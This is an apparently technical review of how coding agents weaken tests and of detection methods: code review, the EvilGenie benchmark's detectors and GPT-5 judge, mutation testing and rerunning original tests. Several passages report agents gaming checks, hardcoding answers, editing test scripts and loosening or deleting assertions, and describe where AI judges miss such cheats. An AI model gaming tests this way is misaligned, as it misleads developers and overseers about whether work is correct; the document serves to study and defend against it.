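
Haque and colleagues found little sign in the raw merge rates that reviewers accept pull requests with tests more often than those without. One might expect such a difference if reviewers cared about tests.

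| Agent | Merged, no test file touched | Merged, test file touched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| Codex | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Copilot | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| Cursor | 75.6% | 71.6% |
| Devin | 60.6% | 44.1% |

Only Devin shows a large difference, with a higher rate for pull requests without tests. But these rates don't account for size. Copilot's pull requests with tests had a median of 323 changed lines, compared with 49 for those without. If large changes are harder to get accepted, reviewers could prefer pull requests with tests even where the rates are equal. Banik and colleagues adjusted for size and found that pull requests with strong assertions had somewhat higher odds of being merged.

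The comparison also gives little information about damage to tests. A pull request counts as touching tests if it adds or modifies a test file, so edits A to D would fall into the same group as a pull request that adds fifty good tests. A pull request that deletes a test file and changes no other tests would count as having no tests.

Haque and colleagues also found that test files often change after the pull request opens. Depending on the agent, between 4% (Codex) and 59% (Devin) of pull requests that touched tests from the start later had one of those files changed again. The study couldn't tell whether an agent or a person made the later changes. Some were presumably made at a reviewer's request. But an agent that loosens a test after the automatic run fails would leave the same record, and a reviewer who had already read the tests would have to reread them to notice.

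### When the volume of code triples

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study's data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

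The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. There were therefore about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
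| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests also became more numerous and longer, so reviewers who read each change as closely as before would probably have commented more often. Some of the approvals without comment may still have followed a careful reading.

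The decline in human review affected both human-written and AI-authored pull requests. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments.

#### Why the follow-up fixes say little about tests

To check whether less review let more faults through, He and colleagues measured how often developers opened a bug fix in the same repository soon after one of their pull requests was merged. Within seven days, this happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-authored pull requests than after others. But heavy AI users open more pull requests of every kind, so the researchers ran the same comparison for new features, which aren't meant to repair faults. Those were also more common, by 4.8 points. The estimated difference between the two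 effects was 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, both well within chance. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise either.

This is some evidence against a sudden, large increase in bugs, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. The measure is imprecise, because 45.5% of pull requests had a follow-up fix within a week anyway. Most of those fixes were presumably unrelated to the pull request, and the data don't show whether they touched the same files.

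A fourteen-day count of fixes by the original author would also miss most weakened tests. Edit B, for example, leaves the program as correct as before. The damage appears when someone later breaks the rule that non-members get free delivery and no test fails. That could happen a year later, and another developer may have to fix it.

### EvilGenie's three detectors

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, compares three ways of detecting agents that cheat on programming puzzles, one of which is an AI judge. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, which Zhong and colleagues also used. Most of the problems can be solved without cheating.

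Each agent got a folder with four files: the problem, an empty solution, a set of test cases and a script that runs the solution on them. The agent had ten minutes and could edit any file. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

The researchers separately analysed nine problems that were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the description. The main comparison covers OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are from 2025.

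The held-out tests raised a flag if a solution passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden case. The second detector flagged any edit to the test cases or the script, and any deletion of them. The third was a language model that read the problem and the final solution and classed the solution as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. (A heuristic here is a partial method that happens to suit the tests, such as returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right.)

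#### How people made the labels

A person read 27 submissions, comprising every one that any detector had flagged and those that GPT-5 had called heuristic but that passed all the tests. Writing fixed answers into the program and changing the tests or the script both counted as reward hacking. Deleting the script after all the tests had passed counted as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking, since it gained the agent nothing.

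The researchers spot-checked some of the submissions that no detector had flagged and assumed the rest were honest. This may make the detectors look better than they are, because a cheating submission that all of them missed would probably be counted as honest.

#### What each detector got wrong

| Detector | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out tests | 7 reward hacks and 3 heuristics | 4 honest attempts | 7 of the 14 reward hacks |
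| Test-file edits | 1 edited script | 5 deletions that gained nothing | All 13 cases of fixed answers |
| GPT-5 as judge | 10 of 12 reward hacks | 3 | 2 |

The first two rows cover all three agents and combine the paper's tables for ordinary and ambiguous problems. The judge's row covers only the 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code.

The four honest attempts that the held-out tests flagged each failed only one hidden case, because they were too slow or overlooked a special case. The tests missed some cheats that passed the hidden cases too, and others that failed even the visible ones. In two submissions on ordinary problems, for example, Claude hardcoded answers for a few cases and still didn't pass. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions also passed every hidden case, because the puzzle's tests didn't cover enough situations.

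The file check caught the one edit that counted as reward hacking. Gemini had changed the test script after a failed run, apparently to fix a supposed error in how the script handled input and output, and had also removed the time limit. Its solution was correct even under the original script. Gemini also made the five deletions (the paper gives six in one place), and those solutions were correct too. The check therefore detected the kinds of changes it was designed to detect, but none of them hid an incorrect program.

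As a judge, GPT-5 made one mistake on the 145 ordinary problems, labeling an honest solution "heuristic" because the code contained an adjustable setting. Its other four errors were on ambiguous problems, where the right label is debatable. On the ordinary problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo made one each, Claude Haiku 3.5 made three, and the much older GPT-3.5 made five. A dozen true cases are too few to rank the better judges.

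#### What the judge could not see

The judge's instructions were to look for attempts to change the test files, but it received only the problem and the solution, so it could detect an attempt only if the solution contained the code for it. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. Without the test cases, the judge could not detect that the agent had given an odd answer to match the bad test.

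In the shipping example, a judge like this would see the same `shipping_fee` before and after edits A, B and C, so a low error rate on puzzles doesn't carry over to weakened tests. Gabor and colleagues also expect judges to do worse on larger codebases, as the monitors did in Zhong and colleagues' experiment.

### AI reviewers on real projects

Unlike a coding puzzle, which fits in one file, a pull request requires the reviewer to work through a whole project. Two newer benchmarks test this kind of review, but neither covers weakened tests.

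Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests that had each introduced a bug, from 98 open-source projects. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people reported the other half afterwards. AI reviewers had access to the whole project and listed their findings in order of severity. Three language models then decided whether any finding matched the known bug. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

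Those figures can't be used as a detection rate for weakened tests, because Yang and colleagues removed review comments about tests when they collected the bugs. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, which matter a lot when most changes to tests are legitimate.

Some of their results suggest what would make a weakened test easier or harder to find. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the diff itself as for bugs that required knowledge of the rest of the project. Edit C is visible in the diff, which shows the old and new assertions next to each other, but noticing Edit D requires knowing the correct fee, which is written elsewhere. Bugs were also harder to detect when a pull request mixed several kinds of change, such as changes to program code, tests and settings. The AI reviewers mostly read and searched, and Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps.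 In a sample of cases the researchers read closely, some reviewers had trusted a misleading pull request description or code comment.

#### Forty finished runs and no change

Shakhabov (2026), in *Autonomous Code Review*, tested AI code review, from first patch to revision, on 12 real GitHub issues from five projects. One model wrote a patch, a second reviewed it, and the first decided which comments to accept and could revise its work. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 took turns as author and reviewer. Each pairing ran twice on every issue, for 48 planned runs. Hidden tests checked the patch before and after the review.

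In the 40 runs that finished, review never changed whether the patch passed the hidden tests. Four patches passed both before and after review, and 36 failed both times.

Review had little chance to help in this experiment. For nine of the 12 issues, the models saw only the title, which may not have been enough for anyone to write a correct patch. All four passes came from the other three issues. The reviewer saw a shortened diff, had a single turn and couldn't open files or run anything. The models had also been given the same issues in earlier trial runs. GPT was the author in six of the eight unfinished runs, so the finished runs may not be typical.

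None of the 36 failures was rescued, but even if they were independent, the true rescue rate could be as high as 8%. The failures came from at most 12 issues, so the uncertainty is larger than that. Shakhabov says the result doesn't show that AI review is useless. The study design also makes it impossible to tell whether the reviewer missed the problem or the author ignored good advice.

For weakened tests, the choice of outcome matters more than any of this, because the hidden tests check only the program and ignore the project's own test files. A reviewer who noticed edit B and made the author restore T2 would have improved the suite without changing the recorded outcome.

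### The missing experiment

The monitor test by Zhong and colleagues is still the closest to a direct measurement, but many of the cheats in it didn't change the tests. Neither those monitors nor Transluce's judges worked like a colleague reviewing a pull request, who reads the diff for any kind of problem, usually with other work waiting.

Researchers could adapt the design that Yang and colleagues used. They would take real pull requests, weaken a test in some, and include similar-looking but legitimate changes in others, such as a real price cut to compare with edit D. The reviewers, human or AI, wouldn't know the study was about tests. The researchers would have to count objections to legitimate changes as well as weakened tests caught, because a reviewer who objects to every changed test will catch every weakened one. They could also give only half of the reviewers the original task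 description. If those reviewers did no better than the rest on changes like edit D, they probably weren't comparing the tests with the task.

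## Can mutation testing expose weakened assertions?

A static check can report that T4's assertion changed from `== 5` to `is not None`, but it can't measure how much weaker T4 has become. Mutation testing measures this by counting how many mutants (copies of the program with one small deliberate fault each) the tests kill. A mutant survives if all the tests pass despite its fault.

### How the procedure works

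The tool first runs the tests on the unmodified program as a control. It sets aside any test that already fails, because that test's failure on a mutant would not indicate that it had detected the change. The tool then creates mutants, each with a single change, by applying rules called mutation operators. These rules include swapping a comparison, changing a constant and deleting a statement.

For each mutant, the tool uses per-test coverage data to run only the tests that reach the changed line. It can stop at the first failure if the goal is only to calculate a mutation score. To identify every test that kills the mutant, it has to run all the tests that reach the line.

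The tool discards as invalid any mutant that doesn't compile or that breaks the test file as it loads. Studies differ on which borderline cases count as kills. *TestEvo-Bench* counts a mutant as killed whenever the test does anything other than pass. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* counts a mutant as killed only if a test that passed the control run then fails or stops with an error, and it leaves out mutants that time out while the tests are loading.

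If the tool generates g mutants, discards x of them and the suite kills k,

mutation score = k / (g − x)

Equivalent mutants are a harder problem. They behave exactly like the original code, so no test can kill them. For example, if all order totals are whole numbers, changing `total >= 50` to `total > 49` makes no difference. Equivalent mutants keep the mutation score below 100% however good the tests are, and no algorithm can identify all of them.

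In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested whether surviving mutants could be killed. They mutated code from 145 pull requests to three Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). For each mutant that survived the project's own tests, a language model had up to eight attempts to write a test that passed on the original code and failed on the mutant. It succeeded for 41% of the survivors in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas. The eighth attempt added no more than 4.3% of the successes in any project, so further attempts would probably not have helped much. The remaining survivors are either equivalent to the original code or very hard to kill, and it isn't known how many are which, so one surviving mutant is weak evidence that a test is bad.

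### Six mutants of the shipping function

These six mutants of `shipping_fee` are typical of what a tool would generate.

| Mutant | Change to the program | Tests that kill it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | `total < 0` becomes `total <= 0` | None |
| M2 | `or` becomes `and` | T2, T3 |
| M3 | `total >= 50` becomes `total > 50` | T2 |
| M4 | `return 0` becomes `return 1` | T2, T3 |
| M5 | `return 5` becomes `return 6` | T4 |
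| M6 | The `raise` is removed | T1 |

The original suite kills five of the six mutants. M1 survives because it behaves differently from the original code only when the total is 0, and no test uses that total. M1 isn't an equivalent mutant, so the suite had a gap before anyone edited the tests.

| Suite | Mutants killed | Kill lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5 of 6 | |
| Edit A (T1 deleted) | 4 of 6 | M6 |
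| Edit B (T2 deleted) | 4 of 6 | M3 |
| Edit C (T4 only rejects `None`) | 4 of 6 | M5 |
| Edit D (the code returns 4 and T4 expects 4) | 5 of 6 | None |

Edits B and C left line coverage at 5/5, but each reduced the number of mutants killed by one. The mutant that newly survives also shows which bug the tests no longer catch. After edit B, for example, free delivery could start just above 50 instead of at 50 without any test failing.

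Edit D does not lower the mutation score because the tool mutates the current program. The same rule that turned 5 into 6 now turns `return 4` into `return 5`, and the edited T4 kills that mutant. But this mutant is the original program, so if the fee should be 5, the score counts rejecting the correct version as a success. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes to the program's current behaviour, not whether that behaviour is right.

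The result also depends on which mutants the tool generates. Suppose someone deletes T3, the only test with a member. T2 kills both mutants that T3 killed, so the score stays at 5 of 6. But the remaining tests would also pass on a program in which membership doesn't affect the fee. A tool that also replaces each condition with `False` would generate that program, and only T3 would kill it.

Edit C could escape detection in a similar way. If the tool had changed `return 5` to `return None` instead of `return 6`, the weakened T4 would still have killed the mutant. A weak assertion can easily catch a missing result, and a test fails on a crash even without an assertion. To expose a loosened check, the tool has to generate plausible wrong values.

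### Comparing old and new tests on the same mutants

A mutation score can stay the same even when a suite stops detecting a fault it used to detect. For example, if an agent deletes T2 and adds a test checking that an order of 0 costs a non-member 5, the new test kills M1, but M3 now survives. The suite still kills five of six mutants.

It is better to run both versions of the tests on the same mutants and list what has been lost. Let K_old be the set of mutants that the tests killed before the change and K_new the set they kill after it. The lost kills are

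L = K_old \ K_new

and for a set M of mutants, the score changes by

(|K_new \ K_old| − |L|) / |M|

New kills can offset lost ones in the mutation score, but the lost kills still appear in the list L. In this example, L contains M3 even though the score changes by (1 − 1) / 6 = 0. L never includes equivalent mutants, since neither version of the tests can kill them.

A lost kill, meaning a mutant that the old suite rejected and the new one accepts, is also much stronger evidence than a low mutation score. The reviewer only has to decide whether that mutant's behaviour would be wrong, without assuming that mutants in general resemble real faults.

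A lost kill doesn't always mean that a test got worse. If T1 compared the error message word for word and someone relaxed it to check only the type of error, every mutant that alters the wording would become a lost kill, though the new test may well be better. There could be many such mutants. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* catalogued 96,790 possible mutants for agents' patches, and a fifth of them changed a piece of text. An empty list of lost kills doesn't prove that the suite is intact either, as the deletion of T3 shows.

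The comparison doesn't work for edit D because both versions of the tests have to run on the same program. The original T4 fails on the new program before anyone adds a fault, so the tool excludes it, although that failure is itself a warning. The remaining old tests kill four mutants and the new tests kill five, so edit D looks like an improvement.

An example from Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, shows why it helps to look at individual mutants. The function has one branch for uppercase text and one for lowercase, but its test checks only the uppercase branch. The test killed 57% of the mutants in one measurement and 55% in another. Neither figure is unusual, so the score alone doesn't reveal the gap. Of the 37 mutants, 35 changed code around the two branches. The test killed the one that changed the uppercase branch, but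 the one that changed the lowercase branch survived, which shows that the test doesn't check that branch.

### Why scores from different code are not comparable

Comparing a project's mutation scores before and after a pull request can miss a weakened test suite, because the pull request usually changes the program and the two scores then come from different mutants. Suppose an agent deletes T2 and adds a function whose tests kill all 14 of its mutants. The score rises from 5 of 6 (83%) to 18 of 20 (90%), even though the suite has lost its only test of the free-delivery threshold.

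The mutation score also depends on the kind of code being tested. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the benchmark's hidden tests killed 88.5% of the mutants that altered a condition but 66.3% of those that altered a constant. If a programmer replaces a chain of conditions with a table of constants, the score could fall even if the tests are as thorough as before.

Mutation scores for the same project can differ widely. Charoosaei and colleagues found that the pandas test suite killed 16.0% of the mutants it ran on, while Leith found that individual pandas tests killed 45.7%. The scores aren't directly comparable because the studies mutated different code. Charoosaei and colleagues mutated functions from pull requests to the input and output module whose changed lines the existing tests didn't fully cover. Leith mutated code that each test was estimated to run, which excluded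 most mutants in untested code.

Mutation testing tools often test a random sample of mutants to save time, which adds noise to the score. If a suite kills about 60% of 100 sampled mutants, the standard error is about five percentage points. Deleting a test that was the only one to kill two or three of those mutants would lower the score by two or three points, a drop that would be impossible to distinguish from chance unless the same sample was used before and after the deletion.

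### How well do agents' tests kill mutants?

*TestEvo-Bench* avoids these problems by running an agent's test and the developer's test for the same change on the same mutants. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 wrote new tests that ran 76.8% of the lines in the changed methods and killed 56.6% of the mutants. The developers' tests had a wider gap, with 80.8% of the lines run and 54.2% of the mutants killed, so the agent's gap does not suggest that it checks the code it runs less thoroughly than developers do.

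The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because coverage counts all the lines in the changed methods, while the mutants are only in lines that the change added, with at most ten mutants per file. Each test also ran alone, so another test in the same suite might have killed some of the mutants that survived.

The benchmark's other track is closer to the problem of weakened tests, because the agent has to repair existing tests that fail after a change and could do so by loosening the assertions. Claude Code's repaired tests killed 44.6% of the mutants, and the developers' killed 46.2%. The other three agents were also 1.4 to 2.0 points behind the developers. The paper gives no margin of error for these differences, and fewer than half of the updated tests had any mutants to run on. Still, the gap should be larger if agents commonly repaired tests by severely weakening them. The original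 tests can't be included in the comparison because the benchmark selected cases where they fail on the new program.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026) ran several sets of tests on 1,962 mutants of code that agents had changed while fixing bugs in 271 tasks. The tests that the agents added or edited killed 68.1% of the mutants, compared with 45.6% for the older versions of the same test files and 77.1% for the hidden tests.

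The first comparison shows that the agents' tests added something useful, but not that agents write better tests than people do. The older tests were written before the fix, so it's not surprising that they check the changed code less well. The hidden tests are a fairer standard because they include the developers' own tests for the fix, though they also include many older tests. The agents' full test files, including old tests, killed 79.7% of the mutants, about as many as the hidden tests did.

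The agents' tests also killed 102 mutants that the hidden tests missed. The same kind of run could reveal weakened tests by listing the mutants that only the older versions of the tests killed. The study covers only patches that solved the task, so it provides little evidence of what agents do to tests when they are stuck.

#### Claude's tests against Django's and pandas'

Leith (August 2026) compared tests from three Python projects. One was Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for Leith over several weeks. The model also wrote all of Extractor's tests, which nobody reviewed or edited. People wrote almost all the tests in the other two projects, pandas and the web framework Django.

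| Mutants taken from | Extractor (Claude) | Django | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines changed in the commit that added the test | 53.2% killed | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Code that the test was estimated to run | 46.3% killed | 50.0% | 45.7% |

Leith concludes that the tests written by recent Claude models are no weaker than the human-written ones. On the second measure, the data rule out Extractor being more than 5.9 percentage points worse than Django, at 95% confidence. But that margin accounts only for random variation in which tests and mutants were sampled. The three projects contain different code, so Extractor's mutants may be easier or harder to kill than Django's. Leith acknowledges that mutation scores have no validated absolute scale, which makes a comparison between projects less convincing than one on shared mutants.

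The conclusion also depends on which models wrote the tests. Leith left out tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier because they seemed considerably worse. In Quay, an open-source container registry, AI judges using a rubric found critical flaws in 10.3% of the tests by those older models and 3.7% of the tests by newer ones. All the results are for Python and one model family.

#### A function with nothing in it

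*SWE Atlas* uses a much cruder mutant. For each of its 90 test-writing tasks, the benchmark empties the function or other code that the agent was asked to test. The agent's tests must pass on the working version and fail on the emptied one. GPT-5.4's test for the mail-handling function in paperless-ngx failed this check because it used messages that had already been seen, so the function had nothing to do. The reference tests use situations where the function has visible effects. In one, deleting messages shrinks the mailbox from three messages to one, which can't happen if the function is empty.

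Among leading models' tests that failed the check, the researchers repeatedly found tests that looked thorough but had weak assertions. The check was also easier to pass than a rubric for covering the required cases. Every model passed the check more often than it satisfied the rubric, typically by 10 to 15 percentage points. Edit C shows that a weakened test may still pass the check. If the benchmark emptied `shipping_fee` so that it returned nothing, the weakened T4 would fail on that version and therefore pass the check. If the emptied version returned 0, as in the paperless-ngx task, the check would catch T4.

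#### Putting the results together

| Study | Agent's tests | Compared with | Mutants killed, agent and comparison | Same mutants? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *TestEvo-Bench* | New tests for changed code | Developers' tests for the same change | 56.6% and 54.2% | Yes |
| *TestEvo-Bench* | Repairs to failing tests | Developers' repairs | 44.6% and 46.2% | Yes |
| *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* | Tests added or edited during a bug fix | Older tests in the same files | 68.1% and 45.6% | Yes |
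| *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* | Tests added or edited during a bug fix | The benchmark's hidden tests | 68.1% and 77.1% | Yes |
| Leith | Tests for a program that Claude wrote | Django's tests | 53.2% and 48.0% | No |

The results look less contradictory when grouped by what the agents' tests are compared with. The agents' tests have a large advantage only over tests written before the change. Compared with developers' tests for the same change, they range from slightly better to about nine points worse, and the worst figure comes from comparing only the tests the agents added with a larger suite. The failures in SWE Atlas are consistent with this, since a test that kills 57% of its mutants still misses many faults.

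None of these studies examined a working suite that an agent had weakened. They show that mutation testing can measure the quality of agents' tests, but not how often it would expose an edit like C in a real pull request.

### Tests that protect a fault

Edit D changed an existing test to match a faulty program. An agent can produce the same result by writing a new test from a program that is already faulty. Zhao and colleagues observed this with faulty Java methods, and Charoosaei and colleagues (October 2026) measured how often it happens.

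The researchers used mutants as stand-ins for bugs a developer might have introduced, keeping only those that the project's tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the diff between them. It then wrote a test for the changed lines, with up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct program.

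| The test passes on | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the faulty program | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Only the correct program | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Neither | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests in the first row pass only while the fault is present. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test expected that error and would fail once someone fixed the bug.

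Most test generators keep only tests that pass on the code they are given. They would therefore discard the tests in the second row, which found the fault, and keep the ones that enforce it. The share of fault-enforcing tests is higher among the tests such a generator would keep, at 11% in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas.

A mutation score can't reveal these fault-enforcing tests and may even rise because of them. The correct program differs from the faulty one by one small change, so a tool could generate it as a mutant, and the fault-enforcing test would kill it. *Mutation testing for the agentic era*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, warns that an agent told to write tests for surviving mutants may also write tests that enforce faults.

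These tests also tend to last. Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its test forward through up to 49 later pull requests, and 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. Almost all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code.

The rates may not carry over to ordinary agent work. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the inputs the paper describes don't include a statement of the pull request's purpose, which an agent would usually have. The figures are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for SciPy of 8.4% to 26.2%. But in all three projects, tests that enforced the fault clearly outnumbered tests that revealed it.

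### Do mutants stand for real faults?

Real bugs are often larger than a swapped operator, and some are caused by missing code. If `shipping_fee` lacked a higher charge for deliveries abroad, no change to its existing lines would represent that mistake. Researchers have therefore asked whether test suites that kill more mutants also catch more real faults.

Just and colleagues reported in 2014 that mutation scores are correlated with real fault detection. Papadakis and colleagues reported in 2018 that the correlation is weak among suites of the same size. According to Leith's summary of their paper, they also found that the suites with the highest mutation scores tended to catch more real faults than other suites of their size. Ranking suites by mutation score is therefore somewhat informative, even if a score can't be converted into a number of bugs.

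Chen and colleagues' objections to the coverage studies also apply to this reply. Their experiment with reduced test suites is more relevant to deleted tests. Most of the reduced suites that killed the same mutants as before still detected the real fault. So if a suite still kills the same mutants after a test is deleted, it has probably kept most of its ability to catch real faults, provided that the mutants cover the code the deleted test was checking.

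Leith also used real bugs to test the three Python projects. For each test, he undid the program changes in the commit that introduced the test and checked whether the test then failed. In each project, 95% to 98% of the tests failed, although tests from the same commits killed only about half of the mutants. The failure rate is partly inflated, because undoing a commit sometimes removes the whole function and any test of it then fails. Still, the results suggest that a test can check the change it was written for and miss half of its mutants.

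A low score is weak evidence that a particular test is defective. Leith had AI agents examine the tests with the lowest scores, and they found defects in 5 of 42 from Extractor, 5 of 46 from pandas and 1 of 50 from Django. They found no defect in more than nine in ten of these tests. The score is still informative, because they found no defects in the 25 Extractor tests with the highest scores.

### The running cost

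The number of test runs grows with the number of mutants. In an example from Trail of Bits, running a full five-minute suite on each of 1,000 mutants takes 83 hours, which is longer than most teams would wait to merge a pull request.

A tool can reduce this by running a few fast, targeted tests first and saving the full suite for the mutants that survive them. It can also try drastic mutants before subtle ones. Slither-mutate, one of Trail of Bits' earlier tools, starts by replacing a statement with an error or commenting out a line. If the tests still pass without a line, they will probably also pass with a swapped operator on it, so the tool skips the subtler mutants there.

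Finding lost kills can take less computation than calculating a score, because only mutants that a deleted or edited test used to kill can be on the list. The tool can therefore start with those tests alone. For edit B, it would run T2 on M1 to M4, the four mutants in the lines that T2 reaches. T2 kills M2, M3 and M4. The tool would then run the remaining tests on those three. T3 kills M2 and M4, so M3 is the lost kill.

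In the larger project, suppose the deleted test takes one second and reaches code with 200 of the 1,000 mutants. The first stage takes less than four minutes. If the test kills 50 of those mutants, the second stage needs at most 50 runs of the five-minute suite, or just over four hours. The second stage should usually take much less time, since the tool can skip tests that don't reach the mutated line and stop as soon as one fails.

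#### Mutating only the changed code

The most common way to reduce the computation is to mutate only the code that a pull request changes, as Google does when it shows mutants to developers during code review. Mutating changed code, as some of the measurements of agents' tests above did, also shows how well the tests check the new work, which is usually what a reviewer wants to know. Charoosaei and colleagues cite earlier research in which mutants relevant to a commit correlated more closely with real bugs than randomly chosen mutants did.

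This approach can also reveal a stale test, such as T4 with its total of 49 after the shop raises its free-delivery threshold to 60. A mutant that changes the new threshold to 59 survives because no test has a total of 59. Before the change, T4 would have killed the equivalent mutant, with a threshold of 49. The surviving mutant is on a line in the diff, so a reviewer would see it next to the new threshold and might realise that T4 needs a total of 59.

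But restricting mutants to changed code can hide a deleted test. Edits A, B and C don't change the program, so the tool would have no mutants to run. More often, an agent would delete a test while working on something else. Suppose it adds a function that prints invoices, tests it well and deletes T2 in the same pull request. Every mutant is in the invoice code, the tests kill all of them, and the score is 100%. M3, the only one of the six mutants that would reveal the deletion, is on a line the pull request didn't touch, so the tool never generates it.

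Charoosaei and colleagues mutated each changed function in full and, if it was a method, the other methods of its class. That would find some losses near the change, but not the loss of T2 if the invoice code is in another file. A tool for finding weakened tests should also mutate the lines that the deleted and edited tests used to run, wherever they are. To find those lines, it needs the per-test coverage from before the pull request, because a deleted test can no longer be traced.

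## What does running the original or hidden tests add?

After edit D, the original T4 fails on the new program, so the mutation comparison has to leave that test out. A team can use this failure directly by running the old tests on the new program. That takes one or two extra runs of the suite, while mutation testing can take hundreds.

### Putting the old tests back

The check starts from the agent's version of the project and replaces every test file with its version from before the pull request. This restores deleted tests and the old assertions in edited ones. The agent's new tests can run separately.

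Snapshot files, shared helpers and the test runner's settings have to be restored too. If T4 passes its result to a helper that the agent has loosened, restoring T4 alone leaves the check weakened. In the set-up that *FrogNano* describes, the hidden tests overwrite only some test files, so an agent's edits to the others can still change the score. The list of the agent's changes also has to be complete. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior-level engineering work, doesn't rely on the project's own Git configuration to capture an agent's changes, because an ignore rule could hide an edited file.

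Some old tests may have failed before the agent started, so the team also needs their results on the old program. The tests to investigate are

F = { t in the original tests : t passes on the old program and fails on the new one }

A test can end up in F for different reasons.

| What happened | Example | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent broke something | The task was to make `shipping_fee` faster, and T4 now gets 4 instead of 5 | Fix the program |
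| The task changed the behaviour | The task was to cut the fee to 4 | Update T4 |
| The test can't run | The agent renamed `shipping_fee` to `delivery_fee`, and the old tests can't find it | Connect the old tests to the new name and run them again |

Shang and colleagues count both failing tests and tests that no longer compile as "breaking". The difference matters here because a test that didn't run hasn't checked anything. If a Python test file can't import a function, none of its tests run, and in Java one outdated call can stop a whole group of tests from compiling, so a wrong fee could go unnoticed. In the shipping example, one line that makes `shipping_fee` another name for `delivery_fee` would let all four tests run again.

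Sometimes the old test was wrong all along, like the fault-enforcing tests that Charoosaei and colleagues studied.

Language models do not yet reliably distinguish broken behaviour from an intended change. *REACCEPT* (2024), which presents a tool for updating outdated tests, reports that a model tended to treat related tests as obsolete after any change to the program. A model with that bias would accept edit D whatever the task was. After the developers gave the tool guidance on when tests do need updating, it identified and updated obsolete tests with 60.16% accuracy, compared with 31.62% for an earlier tool, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025). The REACCEPT tool accepts an updated test if it compiles, passes and covers the changed code, and the weakened T4 of edit C could also meet those criteria.

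### Present breakage and lost protection

| Edit | Original tests on the new program | Mutants that only the old tests kill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (T1 deleted) | All four pass | M6 |
| B (T2 deleted) | All four pass | M3 |
| C (T4 only rejects `None`) | All four pass | M5 |
| D (fee and T4 both changed to 4) | T4 fails | None |

Running the original T4 exposes edit D, which coverage and mutation scores both miss. Running the original tests doesn't reveal that edits A, B and C weakened the suite, because these edits leave `shipping_fee` unchanged and the tests that passed before pass again. The same is true of any pull request that changes only tests, where F is empty no matter how many tests the agent deleted, unless some tests are unstable.

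Running the original tests shows only whether the current program still does what they require. Comparing the original and edited tests on the same mutants shows whether the edits have made the tests less able to catch later faults.

Once edit B's weakened suite is merged, the original tests don't catch the later fault either, because the next pull request starts with T1, T3 and T4 as its original tests. If someone then raises the free-delivery threshold to 51 by mistake, all three pass. A project could keep an older copy of its suite to catch such faults, but more and more of those tests would fail because of intended changes to the program.

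Running the original T4 adds to the static check for edit C by showing that the test still passes on the agent's program, so the program didn't require the looser assertion. A reviewer who sees that can ask the agent, or the person who ran it, why the test changed.

### Tests written from the task

Hidden tests can check what the task asks for, including new behaviour that no old test covers. If the task is to cut the fee to 4, a hidden test for an order of 49 would check for a fee of 4, and edit D would pass. If the task is only to make the function faster, the test would check for 5, and edit D would fail. This works only if the test is based on the task and not on the agent's code. Hidden tests still miss edits A, B and C, which don't change the program.

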